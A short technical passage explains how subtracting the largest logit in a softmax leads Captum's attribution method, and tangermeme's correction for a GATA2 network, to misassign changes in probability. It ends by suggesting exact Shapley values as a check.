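The problem comes from subtracting the largest logit before taking exponentials. This turns the logits (0, 2) into (−2, 0), and Captum attributes the change in each shifted logit to the original logit in the same position. The first logit has not changed, so its attribution is 0 and the fall in probability goes unexplained. If the first logit rises by 0.001, Captum attributes the whole fall to it, even though its own effect is slightly positive. Subtracting the same number in both runs would avoid the error. tangermeme's correction for the GATA2 network has a similar weakness, because it assigns each output of the added operation to a single logit, although the softmax makes each output depend on all of them.

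Detecting a wrong split requires running the network on mixed inputs, which is practical if the baseline differs from the input in only a few features. With ten changed features, 1,024 runs give the exact Shapley values, which a user can compare with the attributions.
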